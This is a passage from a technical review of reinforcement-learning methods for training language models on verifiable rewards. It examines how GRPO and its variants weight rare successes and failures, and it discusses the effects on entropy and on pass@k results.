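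The advantage disappeared when the models had already learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to reason. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 38% to between 53% and 56% on MATH under every weighting tested, and a 1.5B DeepSeek model trained on other mathematics problems also showed no notable difference between weightings. On MATH, the Llama model soon had almost no prompts with pass rates just above zero, so the extra weight applied to few prompts.

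These experiments were designed to test rare successes, but they also provide some evidence about rare failures. On a prompt with one failure in 16, the multiplier is about 1 for Linear-REINFORCE, about 4 for GRPO and the other two asymmetric methods, and 17 for Uniform-REINFORCE. The puzzle model reached about 80% with a multiplier of either 1 or 4, as long as hard prompts got extra weight, so GRPO's emphasis on rare failures made no noticeable difference. Uniform-REINFORCE weights the hardest prompts about as heavily as Linear-REINFORCE does, yet it reached only 74%, which suggests that a multiplier of 17 on nearly solved prompts was too much. The comparison is confounded, however, because the asymmetric methods also penalize groups in which every rollout fails. Removing that penalty from Plateau-REINFORCE made it worse, though still better than GRPO.

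Heckel and colleagues also asked which multiplier raises a single prompt's pass rate fastest. In their model of training, p grows at a rate proportional to pq·m(p). They fix the total of m(p) over the range of pass rates so that the comparison doesn't just favor larger steps. The time needed is the sum of 1/(pq·m(p)) over that range, and the multiplier that minimizes it is 1/√(pq), which GRPO uses. If time at each pass rate is weighted by 1/p, because successes are harder to find at low pass rates, the best multiplier becomes 1/(p√q), as in Sqrt-REINFORCE.

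This second calculation accounts for the scarcity of successes but not the scarcity of failures, although a group without failures gives no update either. If it accounted for both, in proportion to 1/(pq), the best multiplier would be 1/(pq). Uniform-REINFORCE uses that multiplier, and it did no better than GRPO on the puzzles. The theory's answer therefore depends heavily on how it accounts for scarcity, so it is a weak argument for any particular weight on rare failures.

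*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tested the 1/p multiplier on larger problems. Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7B and 4B parameters, were trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's. MaxRL gives a prompt with one failure in 16 about a quarter of GRPO's multiplier, so reducing the emphasis on rare failures did not lower average accuracy.

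Average accuracy on difficult benchmarks is a poor measure of reliability, though, because most of the room for improvement is on problems the model usually fails. The paper's measurements of pass rates on individual prompts are more relevant. GRPO and RLOO drove these rates towards 0 or 1, whereas MaxRL kept them spread across the range. The paper counts this in MaxRL's favor, because a user who samples many answers won't find a correct one if the pass rate is 0. But a user who needs every attempt to succeed wants as many prompts as possible to have pass rates close to 1.

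### Dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division with a different argument, based on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is low, the gradient stays accurate over a greater distance, so a larger step is safe.

If a prompt's pass rate is p and its failure rate is q, the curvature of the pass rate is provably at most proportional to pq, the variance of the reward, so it is low on prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. This alone would suggest dividing by the variance. But pq can change during a step, and the bound proven to hold over the whole step is proportional to √(pq), which gives GRPO's divisor. On this account, a lone failure gets a large penalty because the step is longer where the pass rate responds smoothly.

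Dividing by the standard deviation improves their guaranteed rate of convergence when that standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4. The highest possible value is 0.5, and in one of their runs the average fell to about 0.19. The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified model with one right answer per problem, and prompts whose gradients don't interfere with one another. On GSM8K, they found that the last assumption held approximately at the start of training but not at the end.

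In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, the methods performed similarly for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation led to higher training accuracy than only subtracting the mean, by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The gap later narrowed but did not close. Dividing the rewards for all prompts by a single batch-wide standard deviation did worse than dividing prompt by prompt, so a larger overall step doesn't explain the gain.

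The three versions ended within one standard deviation of each other over three seeds when the 7B model being trained could already solve most of its training problems. This casts some doubt on the claim that GRPO's weighting helps with rare failures, since rare failures should matter most when the training set is largely solved. Ge and colleagues explain that few prompts still produced any update, and that those few were too similar for GRPO's division to change their relative weights.

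The IS-GRPO variant kept a small lead in that run. It picks prompts with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, then applies GRPO's update, which divides by that standard deviation. In the idealized algorithm, the two factors cancel, so the average update is proportional to the gradient of the plain pass rate, as in Dr. GRPO. IS-GRPO's advantage comes from spending fewer rollouts on prompts the model always solves, which doesn't require a preference for rare failures.

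Other experiments found little effect from the division. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6%, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two different seeds. The difference between the methods was no larger than the variation between seeds. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that the division made no difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

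Removing the division did make a difference when Li and colleagues used scores from a learned reward model on open-ended requests. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. When a reward model gives every answer in a group nearly the same score, most of the remaining variation may be noise that an exact verifier wouldn't produce, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies it.

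### Weak signals on nearly solved prompts

Even with an exact verifier, prompts whose rewards vary little can cause trouble if the training objective has terms besides the reward. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted the training prompts for multi-turn agents into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, but the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus was about the same in every group. So these two terms dominated the update on the prompts with the least variance.

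Neither term depends on whether the answer is right, and Wang and colleagues argue that both therefore gradually erase differences between the model's responses to different prompts. They call the result template collapse, in which the model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the problem. To prevent it, they rank the prompts in each batch by variance and train only on the highest-ranked ones. This improved performance on planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming tasks.

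A prompt with one failure in 16 rollouts has a variance of 0.059, compared with 0.25 for an even split, so this filter tends to discard rare failures. It also tends to discard rare successes, because the variance is the same when 15 of the 16 rollouts fail. Heckel and colleagues found prompts with those rare successes worth emphasizing when training from scratch. The two results are compatible if the trouble comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Dropping both terms removes the competing gradient, and the main remaining reason to skip these prompts is that their updates are noisy.

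### Separate weights for rare successes and rare failures

GRPO ties the treatment of rare failures to that of rare successes, since exchanging p and q turns one weight into the other. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, separate them by giving each its own exponent:

success: (q/p)^a

failure: −(p/q)^b

Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives GRPO, and setting both to 0 gives every rollout a weight of +1 or −1. The total weight peaks at a pass rate of 1 − a for successes and b for failures, so under GRPO both peak at 50%. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with various exponents and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

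| Method | Success exponent a | Failure exponent b | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 53.71 |
| Only failures weighted by rarity | 0 | 0.5 | 54.49 |
| Only successes weighted by rarity | 0.5 | 0 | 55.31 |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.50 |
| Dr. GRPO | – | – | 58.14 |
| AsymGRPO, best setting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 59.36 |

The second row is the most direct test of weighting failures by how rare they are. This weighting improves on constant weights by 0.8 points, half the gain from weighting successes by rarity. Applying both gains 2.8 points.

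The best setting moves the peak for successes to a pass rate of 10% and the peak for failures to 40%. In a group of 16, a lone success then gets a weight of 11.4 and a lone failure gets 2.95, compared with 3.87 for either under GRPO. This agrees with the results of Heckel and colleagues and of MaxRL that rare successes should get more weight than GRPO gives them, but rare failures should not. Dr. GRPO also beat GRPO here, which is further evidence that dividing by the standard deviation is unnecessary, although Dr. GRPO also treats answer length differently.

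The exact exponents are less trustworthy. Changing the failure exponent from 0.4 to 0.5, with the success exponent still at 0.9, lowered accuracy from 59.36% to 56.64%. That change alters a lone failure's weight by less than a third, so the 2.7-point drop may well be chance variation between runs. The comparison also favors AsymGRPO because its settings were picked as the best of many on the same benchmark average.

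Gu and colleagues then reversed GRPO's rule for failures, so that a failure got the most weight on prompts where failures were most common. Accuracy fell below GRPO's and deteriorated late in training. They conclude that penalties should grow as failures become rarer. But the reversed rule gives a failure the same weight as a success on the same prompt, √(q/p), so it also undoes the subtraction of the mean. The extra noise from a poorer baseline could explain some of the drop in accuracy, as could the shift of weight towards hard prompts. A cleaner test would keep GRPO's total weight on each prompt and change only the split between successes and failures.

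## The case for choosing among failures

Weighting failures by rarity still gives the same weight to every failure on a prompt and to every token in those failures, even though a wrong answer can contain a lot of correct work. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes 32 rollouts on a competition problem that asks for the sum of all possible radii of a circle tangent to a parabola. Every rollout found the two values that lead to radii of 9 and 41, which give the right answer of 50. But nine rollouts kept only the 9, four kept only the 41, and six allowed negative radii, which made the sum 0. A binary reward penalizes the correct derivation in those 19 rollouts as heavily as the mistake at the end.

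Search agents have the same problem when they find the right documents and then misread them. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes adjusting the penalty for each step of a failed rollout. It treats documents that successful rollouts retrieved as probably useful, uses them to estimate how likely each step is to be correct, and multiplies that step's penalty by 1 minus the estimate. A step with an estimate of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its penalty. Repeated searches keep their full penalty, since the model could otherwise avoid penalties by repeating the same query.

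### Likely and unlikely tokens

As the earlier three-token example showed, penalizing a likely token spreads out the model's choices, while penalizing an unlikely one narrows them. A more lopsided case also shows where the penalized token's probability goes. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the rollout fails, and the step size is again 1.

| Penalized token | Change in the logits of A, B, C | New probabilities | Entropy (0.36 before) |
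|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.90) | −0.10, +0.09, +0.01 | 0.882, 0.107, 0.011 | 0.40 |
| C (0.01) | +0.90, +0.09, −0.99 | 0.956, 0.043, 0.002 | 0.19 |

Penalizing A spreads the distribution a little. Penalizing C lowers C's probability by less than 0.01 but raises A's by 0.056, and most of that increase comes from B, which the model didn't write. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the penalized output gets less likely. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers.

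YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, work out which tokens gain. For a small step of size η, a penalty on a token with probability p_s changes the probability p_i of any other token by about

η·p_i·(p_s + p_i − Σp²)

where Σp² is the sum of all the squared probabilities, 0.818 in this example. When C takes the penalty, A gains because 0.01 + 0.90 is above 0.818, and B loses because 0.01 + 0.09 is below it. When A takes the penalty, both of the others gain.

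Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derived a similar rule for entropy and checked it against ordinary GRPO training. On three models, their estimates of the entropy change correlated with the measured change at 0.61 to 0.72 (rank correlation), so the rule is useful but far from exact. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports the same pattern, in which entropy rises after heavier penalties on likely tokens and falls after heavier penalties on unlikely ones.

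Overall, penalties spread the distribution only where the likely tokens lead to failure at a higher rate than the unlikely ones. The model writes A ninety times as often as C, so A is also penalized far more often. If all three tokens led to failure at the same rate, the effects of the penalties would cancel on average and the distribution would not change.

Penalizing only one kind of token didn't work as a remedy when YSS and colleagues tried it on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with mathematics problems. Training only on the likely tokens in failures raised entropy until the model wrote random text. Training only on the unlikely ones often improved the reward early, but the model ended up writing confident, repetitive text. Neither approach included successes, which might have steadied training, but a run on the likely tokens of both successes and failures also collapsed quickly.

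### Errors the model has grown confident in

Other methods choose among whole rollouts. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, noticed that as GRPO training went on, a substantial share of wrong answers became much more probable than they had been under the reference model. They argue that these errors take up probability that other attempts could use. Their method, ACE (Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty), scores each wrong answer by

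c = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

and multiplies its GRPO penalty by 1 + α·log(1 + eᶜ), with α = 1 by default. A wrong answer that has become 7.4 times as likely has a score of 2 and gets 3.13 times the usual penalty. An unchanged one gets 1.69 times, and one with a score of −3 gets 1.05 times. Successes keep their ordinary advantages.

Xu and colleagues trained three models with and without ACE on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per prompt and keeping all other settings the same. The table shows average pass@32 over five training runs, in percent, on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test set.

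| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with ACE | DAPO | DAPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.6 | 88.6 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.1 |

The gains over GRPO are much larger than the variation between runs. The gains over DAPO are smaller, and on two of the three models the confidence intervals overlap. Pass@1 rose by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. On Llama, every trained model did worse than the untrained one when given 32 attempts.

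It is less clear that the gains come from choosing among failures. The scores of 2, 0 and −3 above are for whole rollouts, but in training Xu and colleagues divide each score by the number of tokens. A 500-token wrong answer that has become 7.4 times as likely then scores 0.004, which gives it a multiplier of 1.695, compared with 1.693 for an unchanged answer. Even if every token had become 10% more likely, the multiplier would be only 1.74. In practice, ACE may come close to multiplying every failure by 1.7, which would give failures more weight without distinguishing much between them.

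Their test of different values of α on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits either reading. The second column gives the multiplier for an unchanged wrong answer.

| α | Multiplier | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 1.00 | 73.4 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 73.5 | 91.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 73.8 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 74.2 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 73.5 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 72.4 | 92.0 |

Xu and colleagues don't report a run that multiplied every failure by 1.69, which would settle whether choosing among failures helps more than penalizing them all equally. Their closest test replaces log(1 + eᶜ) with c when c is positive and with 0 otherwise, so unchanged answers get no extra penalty. This version reached 93.1% at 32 attempts, about 60% of ACE's gain over GRPO. The result supports choosing, but if the scores are really so small, this version hardly differs from GRPO and its gain is hard to explain.

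A model's growing confidence in a wrong answer is also an unreliable sign that the error is harmful. Training makes standard formatting and sound routine steps more likely, so a wrong answer full of both can score highly because of its good parts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how well calibrated the reference model is.

### Errors the model repeats

Liu, Xu and colleagues look at agreement instead. Their method, Error Diversity Advantage Shaping (EDAS), sorts the failures in a group by final answer. If they all gave the same wrong answer, EDAS makes every penalty 20% heavier. If the answers differ, it moves some of the penalty from rare wrong answers to common ones. The adjustment, as a fraction of the ordinary penalty, is

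0.4 × (−log f − H) / log n

where f is the share of the failures that gave this answer, H is the entropy of those shares and n is the number of failures. A positive value makes the penalty lighter. With eight failures, of which six answered 9 and two answered 41, the penalty on each 9 grows by 5% and the penalty on each 41 shrinks by 16%. The total stays the same. If every wrong answer is different, nothing changes.

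The case for using final answers rests partly on comparing the reasoning in failed rollouts. A judge model (Gemini 3 Flash) compared pairs of failed rollouts on 127 competition problems. On 94% of the problems, two rollouts with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a basic mistake than two with different wrong answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that training improved the model more often on problems where its wrong answers had been more varied. They measured variety as the number of distinct wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers. This measure tends to be higher on easy problems, because a problem with a single failure always scores 1. But the trend also held among problems the model had failed in all 32 attempts, where this bias doesn't apply.

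They trained three Qwen3 models with ten rollouts per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and method | Without EDAS | With EDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 36.75 | 38.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 47.82 | 54.11 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 51.84 | 53.73 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 27.14 | 37.02 |

On programming tasks, where EDAS sorts failures by the type of error Python reports, the average rose from 54.19% to 55.64%. EDAS also helped on problems that the untrained model never solved in 32 attempts. Of 64 such problems for Qwen3-8B, DAPO made 22 solvable and EDAS made 30 solvable. Of 54 for Qwen3-4B, DAPO made 22 solvable and EDAS made 24 solvable.

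The largest gains look too large for the change that produced them. EDAS changes a penalty by at most 40%, and usually by much less. The 8B comparison also has a weak baseline. The 4B and 8B models both started at about 34%, but after DAPO the 8B model was four points behind the 4B model, which suggests that its DAPO run went badly. The results give only one figure per method, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. The experiments also lack a DAPO run with slightly heavier penalties on all failures, which would show whether the sorting matters.

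Agreement is also an imperfect sign. Two rollouts can reach the same number through different mistakes, as Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In programming, the categories are even coarser, because every program that runs but fails a test counts as the same error. If the answer key is wrong, the most common answer marked as a failure may well be correct.

### Groups with no success

Both ACE and EDAS adjust penalties that GRPO already assigns, so neither has any effect on a group in which every rollout fails. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 rollouts per prompt. Nearly 45% of groups had no success early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of such groups and a model's performance. One would expect roughly that anyway, because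 a better model fails completely on fewer problems.

Because a fixed penalty on these groups can add nothing but noise, Feng and colleagues make the penalty depend on confidence, which gives it a direction. They treat π(y)/D as the model's estimate of the probability that answer y is right, where D is a constant for each prompt that reflects how many right answers it has. Fitting this estimate to the verifier's marks by maximum likelihood gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of

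−π(y) / (D − π(y))

The penalty for a wrong answer therefore rises from almost zero for an unlikely answer to a large value for a confident one. The method, called LENS, measures confidence by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because the probability of a long answer is always tiny. When every answer in a group is wrong, LENS sets D to twice the highest geometric mean in the group, divides the penalties by the group size and subtracts their mean.

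Subtracting the mean gives the less confident wrong answers positive advantages, so training makes them more likely even though the verifier rejected them. Nothing in the group indicates that they are closer to being right. The update works much like an entropy bonus limited to problems the model can't solve, which is reasonable if the model needs to try different answers but useless if it has no realistic chance of finding the right one.

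LENS did better than GRPO on the MATH test set with both models, averaged over two runs. Llama's pass@1 was 54.1% with GRPO and 56.6% with LENS, and its pass@16 was 72.7% and 75.3%. For Qwen-2.5-3B, pass@1 rose from 67.1% with GRPO to 68.6% with LENS, and pass@16 from 82.7% to 84.4%. Feng and colleagues also trained Llama on a different set of problems with several versions of the method, once each, to see which part mattered.

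| Version | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.88 | 82.80 |
| Confidence weights only in groups with a success | 57.42 | 83.20 |
| Confidence weights only in groups with no success | 58.14 | 83.40 |
| Both (LENS) | 58.64 | 83.40 |

The published formula gives very little weight to the groups GRPO ignores, even though most of the gain appears to come from them. Suppose half of 16 wrong answers have an average token probability of 0.9 and half have 0.8. Their advantages are −0.006 and +0.006, and LENS multiplies the group's contribution by 0.25. The smallest penalty GRPO gives a failure in any mixed group of 16 is 0.26, more than 150 times as large as the result. Either the code differs from the formula or a difference of 1.3 points is within the noise of a single run. The choice of training problems made a far bigger difference. GRPO's pass@16 on the same test set was 72.7%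 with one training set and 82.8% with the other.

Groups with no successes can also help training when failures carry no penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which about 90% of groups failed completely at the start. Removing every group with identical rewards made GRPO substantially worse. The suggested reason is that training took several passes over each batch, and on prompts whose groups had identical rewards, the updates pulled the model back towards the version that had generated the rollouts.

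### How successes and failures cancel

A uniform penalty on a failure also falls on its correct steps, but many of those steps are usually rewarded in the successes from the same group. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward and penalty cancel on what successes and failures share, leaving credit or blame only where they differ.

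In the group of eight with two successes, Dr. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. A step's net credit is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts it appears in, so no one has to label the steps. A step in all eight rollouts gets 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. A step in both successes and two of the failures gets +1.0, and a step only in the six failures gets −1.5.

The calculation assumes that raising or lowering a token's probability in one rollout moves the same token's probability in the same direction in another. Cheng and colleagues estimate the size of this effect as the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two contexts, multiplied by (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the token's probabilities in the two places. At probabilities of 0.5 the second factor is 0.25, and at 0.99 it is 0.0001, so the effect occurs mostly at repeated tokens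 the model was unsure of. To check this, they removed such tokens from an update and measured the probability of another occurrence of the same token. The removed tokens had been raising that probability in about 75% of cases, compared with 50% for tokens removed at random.

Cheng and colleagues found that during GRPO training, nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction to their rollout's advantage, so many tokens in failures became more likely and many in successes became less likely. When they trained on successes alone, this largely stopped, and the updates went mostly to formatting and template tokens. They also estimated the value of individual tokens by completing the answer many times with and without each one. Tokens that GRPO had made more likely were worth more, on average, than those it had made less likely, whether they came from successes or failures. The gap was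 small, but it grew with more rollouts per prompt.

Cancellation makes the update less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. On fresh rollouts, training on successes alone gives the same average update as training on successes and failures together, so the updates from formatting tokens would also cancel in positive-only training if the groups were large enough. But Cheng and colleagues took four steps per batch, so positive-only training's pull towards the older model may also have favored formatting.

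It therefore helps to keep a prompt's successes and failures in the same update. Common training software splits a batch at random, so they can end up in different updates. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary run had collapsed, keeping each prompt's rollouts together and balancing the number of successes and failures raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0%. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-1.7B (31.9% to 36.1%) and Qwen3-4B (49.1% to 50.8%). Putting successes and failures in separate updates made training much worse.

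If this account is right, choosing among failures can keep the rewards and penalties for a shared step from canceling out. Multiplying all the failure penalties in the example by ACE's 1.69 gives a step that appears in all eight rollouts −1.04 instead of 0. EDAS avoids most of this problem because it usually keeps the total penalty fixed. But cancellation can't help with a correct step that no success shares, or with a group that has no successes. The step-by-step method for search agents and LENS try to address these cases, though the search method also needs successes for comparison.

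### Dropping failures instead

Each of these methods needs more tuning than a single weight for all failures. ACE adds a strength and a reference model. EDAS adds two strengths, a cap and, for every new kind of task, a definition of "the same error". LENS adds a weight for groups without successes and a rule for estimating D. None of the three papers compares its method with a uniform failure weight tuned as carefully.

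YSS and colleagues conclude that picking out the useful failures is too difficult when rewards are only right or wrong, so their method, Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO), drops all failures. Like GRPO, it computes each response's advantage relative to its group, but it updates only on responses with positive advantages. With right-or-wrong rewards and fresh rollouts, this leaves only the part of Dr. GRPO's average update that comes from successes, (1 − p)∇p, so easy prompts get less weight. On mathematics and on questions that require searching several documents, WAPO matched or beat GRPO, DAPO and a related method, GSPO, with three models of three to four billion parameters. Its lead was clearest where the other methods collapsed.

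That seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose positive-only models fell behind. YSS and colleagues also tested plain positive-only training, and it levelled off below WAPO. They attribute this to its lack of a correction for old data, but it also lacks WAPO's way of shrinking the update on a prompt as the model gets better at it.

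## Do heavier penalties preserve diverse answers?

Supporters of heavier penalties expect them to keep entropy high, which would also keep pass@k high. Critics answer that the penalties only delay the loss of diversity, or that the variety they preserve doesn't solve additional problems. Zhu and colleagues' results favor the supporters, but their largest gaps are between training only on failures and training only on successes. Someone already using GRPO needs to know what happens when failures get more weight and everything else stays the same. Decugis and colleagues, at Meta, came closest to testing this.

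### Doubling the weight of failures

The researchers trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems, using unit tests as the verifier. The smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, solved about 30% of its training problems after learning to write out its reasoning by imitating worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The larger model, Code World Model 32B, could already reason at length, so the researchers removed easy problems from its training set until it initially solved about 50% of the rest.

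Decugis and colleagues use a GRPO baseline that subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They test a variant, which they call AsymGRPO, that keeps each success's advantage the same and divides each failure's by a number δ, so δ = 0.5 doubles the weight of failures. In the group of eight with two successes, this changes each failure's advantage from −0.25 to −0.50 and leaves each success's at 0.75. Gu and colleagues use the name AsymGRPO for a different method.

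Weighting failures more heavily helped at first. Reward and pass@1 rose quickly, and entropy stayed high. Later, reward declined, pass@100 dropped, and GRPO caught up. The table gives the 7B model's results, in percent, on two versions of LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming problems) and on AIME 2025.

| Method | LiveCodeBench v6, k=1 | v6, k=100 | LiveCodeBench v5, k=1 | v5, k=100 | AIME 2025, k=1 | AIME 2025, k=100 |
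|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 21.9 | 71.2 | 21.3 | 70.8 |
| REINFORCE | 29.4 | 55.8 | 40.7 | 69.8 | – | – |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 80.6 | 24.6 | 68.3 |
| Failures doubled (δ = 0.5) | 35.7 | 60.5 | 53.4 | 79.6 | 26.6 | 66.0 |
| Baseline shifted from the mean | 38.1 | 63.0 | 54.1 | 79.2 | 27.5 | 63.3 |
| Only a group's lone success (Pass@8) | 33.8 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 80.0 | 24.4 | 70.4 |
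| Harder prompts favored (Power α = 2) | 40.3 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 82.1 | 26.6 | 64.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 56.1 | 82.0 | 28.6 | 68.3 |

Doubling the failures lowered pass@100 on all three tests, and on AIME 2024 as well, by between 1.0 and 2.3 points. The direction is consistent, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Decugis and colleagues do report standard deviations, but they compute them by regrouping test answers from one trained model, so these say nothing about how much a second training run would differ. The row with the shifted baseline gives a rough idea. If that run used the shift of 0.01 they cite, its advantages barely differ from GRPO's, yet its pass@100 is 1.4 points lower on LiveCodeBench v5 and 5 points lower on AIME 2025. (A small constant shift can build up on old data, so this may not be pure chance either.)

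The runs also differ in length, because each method's results come from its best checkpoint. On LiveCodeBench v5, that checkpoint came at 20,000 steps for GRPO, 40,000 with failures weighted double, and 50,000 for Power α = 2.

With most of these methods, the model could solve many more programming problems in 100 attempts after training than before. GRPO raised pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6 by about ten points. Under GRPO, the drop in pass@100 that worries supporters of heavier penalties occurred only on AIME 2025, a mathematics test unlike anything in the reinforcement-learning data. REINFORCE also lost 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench v5.

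Doubling the weight on failures also changes how much each prompt counts, which confounds the comparison. With δ = 0.5, successes are weighted by q and failures by 2p, so the average update on fresh rollouts is (q + 2p)∇p, or (1 + p)∇p. A prompt with a 90% pass rate then counts 1.7 times as much as one with a 10% pass rate, whereas the two count equally under the GRPO baseline. On fresh data, the balance between successes and failures therefore affects the focus on easy or hard prompts, although Decugis and colleagues describe the two as independent choices. Part of the small loss in pass@100 could come from the extra weight on easy prompts.

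### Higher entropy without more solutions

Across the methods that Decugis and colleagues compared, entropy correlated with neither pass@100 nor learning speed. Entropy instead followed the ratio of m_S·p to m_F·q, where m_S and m_F are the positive and negative masses, p is the pass rate, and q is 1 − p. At a pass rate of 0.3, this ratio is 0.43 for both GRPO and Power α = 2, but their pass@100 scores on LiveCodeBench v6 differ by 3.5 points.

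Their entropy formula can't explain this pattern, because its term for unequal masses has the wrong sign for their argument and should not be there at all. For natural policy gradient, which their proof invokes, the correct first-order change is

ΔH = −η·Cov(A, log π)

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance, which stays the same when a constant is added to every advantage.

The corrected formula makes the experimental result harder to explain. When success has an advantage of w_S and failure has −w_F, the covariance is (w_S + w_F) times that of a plain reward of 1 or 0. At a pass rate of 0.3, doubling the weight on failures raises that sum from 1.0 to 1.3. If right answers are usually more likely than wrong ones, entropy should then fall 30% faster, but it fell more slowly. The extra entropy must have come from something the formula's average over fresh data leaves out, such as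 noise in individual steps, PPO's clipping, or the slightly old rollouts in the asynchronous system. A trainer who changes any of these might not see the same effect.

### A weight change in one direction

To explain why failure-heavy training stalled, Decugis and colleagues compared the model's weights before and after training, focusing on the output head, the matrix that converts the model's internal state into a logit for each token. A singular value decomposition splits the change in this matrix into separate directions and measures the size of each. If nearly all the change lies along one direction, the model has learned a single pattern of logit changes, which it applies more or less strongly depending on the context.

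After 500 steps, at least 84% of the change was along one direction for every method measured. Under GRPO, that share later fell to 62%. With failures given double weight and a longer context, it was 96%, and the output head accounted for about 88% of the total change in the model, compared with less than 10% under GRPO. The dominant direction lowered the logits of more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Chinese, Russian, Thai and Arabic text. Much of what the model learned from its failures was therefore to avoid tokens that don't belong in code.

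Their explanation is that programs fail in many unrelated ways, so the corrections from different failures cancel except for this shared lesson. In support, the internal states of tokens in right answers were 2.4 to 4.4 times as similar to one another as those in wrong answers. In another check, they averaged the corrections from 8,968 tokens in successes and 54,700 in failures. If the two groups differed only in size, the average for failures should have been 0.40 times that for successes, because more of the noise cancels in a bigger group. It was 0.73 to 0.79 times as large. The corrections from failures therefore canceled less than expected, which counts against the explanation, although Decugis and colleagues take the result as confirmation.

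Decugis and colleagues also periodically reset the last four layers towards their original weights. The resets erased most of the gains from failure-heavy training but improved GRPO's results, so the location of the change did matter. In the 32B model the concentration was weaker, at 46% along one direction with δ = 0.8 and 2% under GRPO. They give no pass@k results for the failure-heavy run at that size.

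### Shifting weight to harder prompts

Changing how much each prompt counted improved pass@100 more than changing the weight of failures. The Power α method multiplies every advantage on a prompt with pass rate p by (1 − p)^(α−1), up to a constant. With α = 2, the multiplier is 0.9 for a prompt with a 10% pass rate and 0.1 for one with a 90% pass rate. The average update on fresh rollouts is then (1 − p)∇p, half the gradient of pass@2. WAPO has the same average update even though it drops failures, so the update direction that helped diversity here doesn't depend on penalizing them.

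*F-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar benefit from reducing the weight of easy prompts. On AIME 2025, GRPO with eight rollouts per group had a higher pass@1 than GRPO with two, but a lower pass@256. Multiplying the advantages by a power of 1 − p recovered the lost pass@256.

The paper's explanation concerns groups that produce an update but happen to contain no example of a rare right answer. In the earlier three-answer model, where A (0.5) and B (0.1) are right and C (0.4) is wrong, the chance that a group of N contains both A and C but not B is

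0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ − 0.4ᴺ

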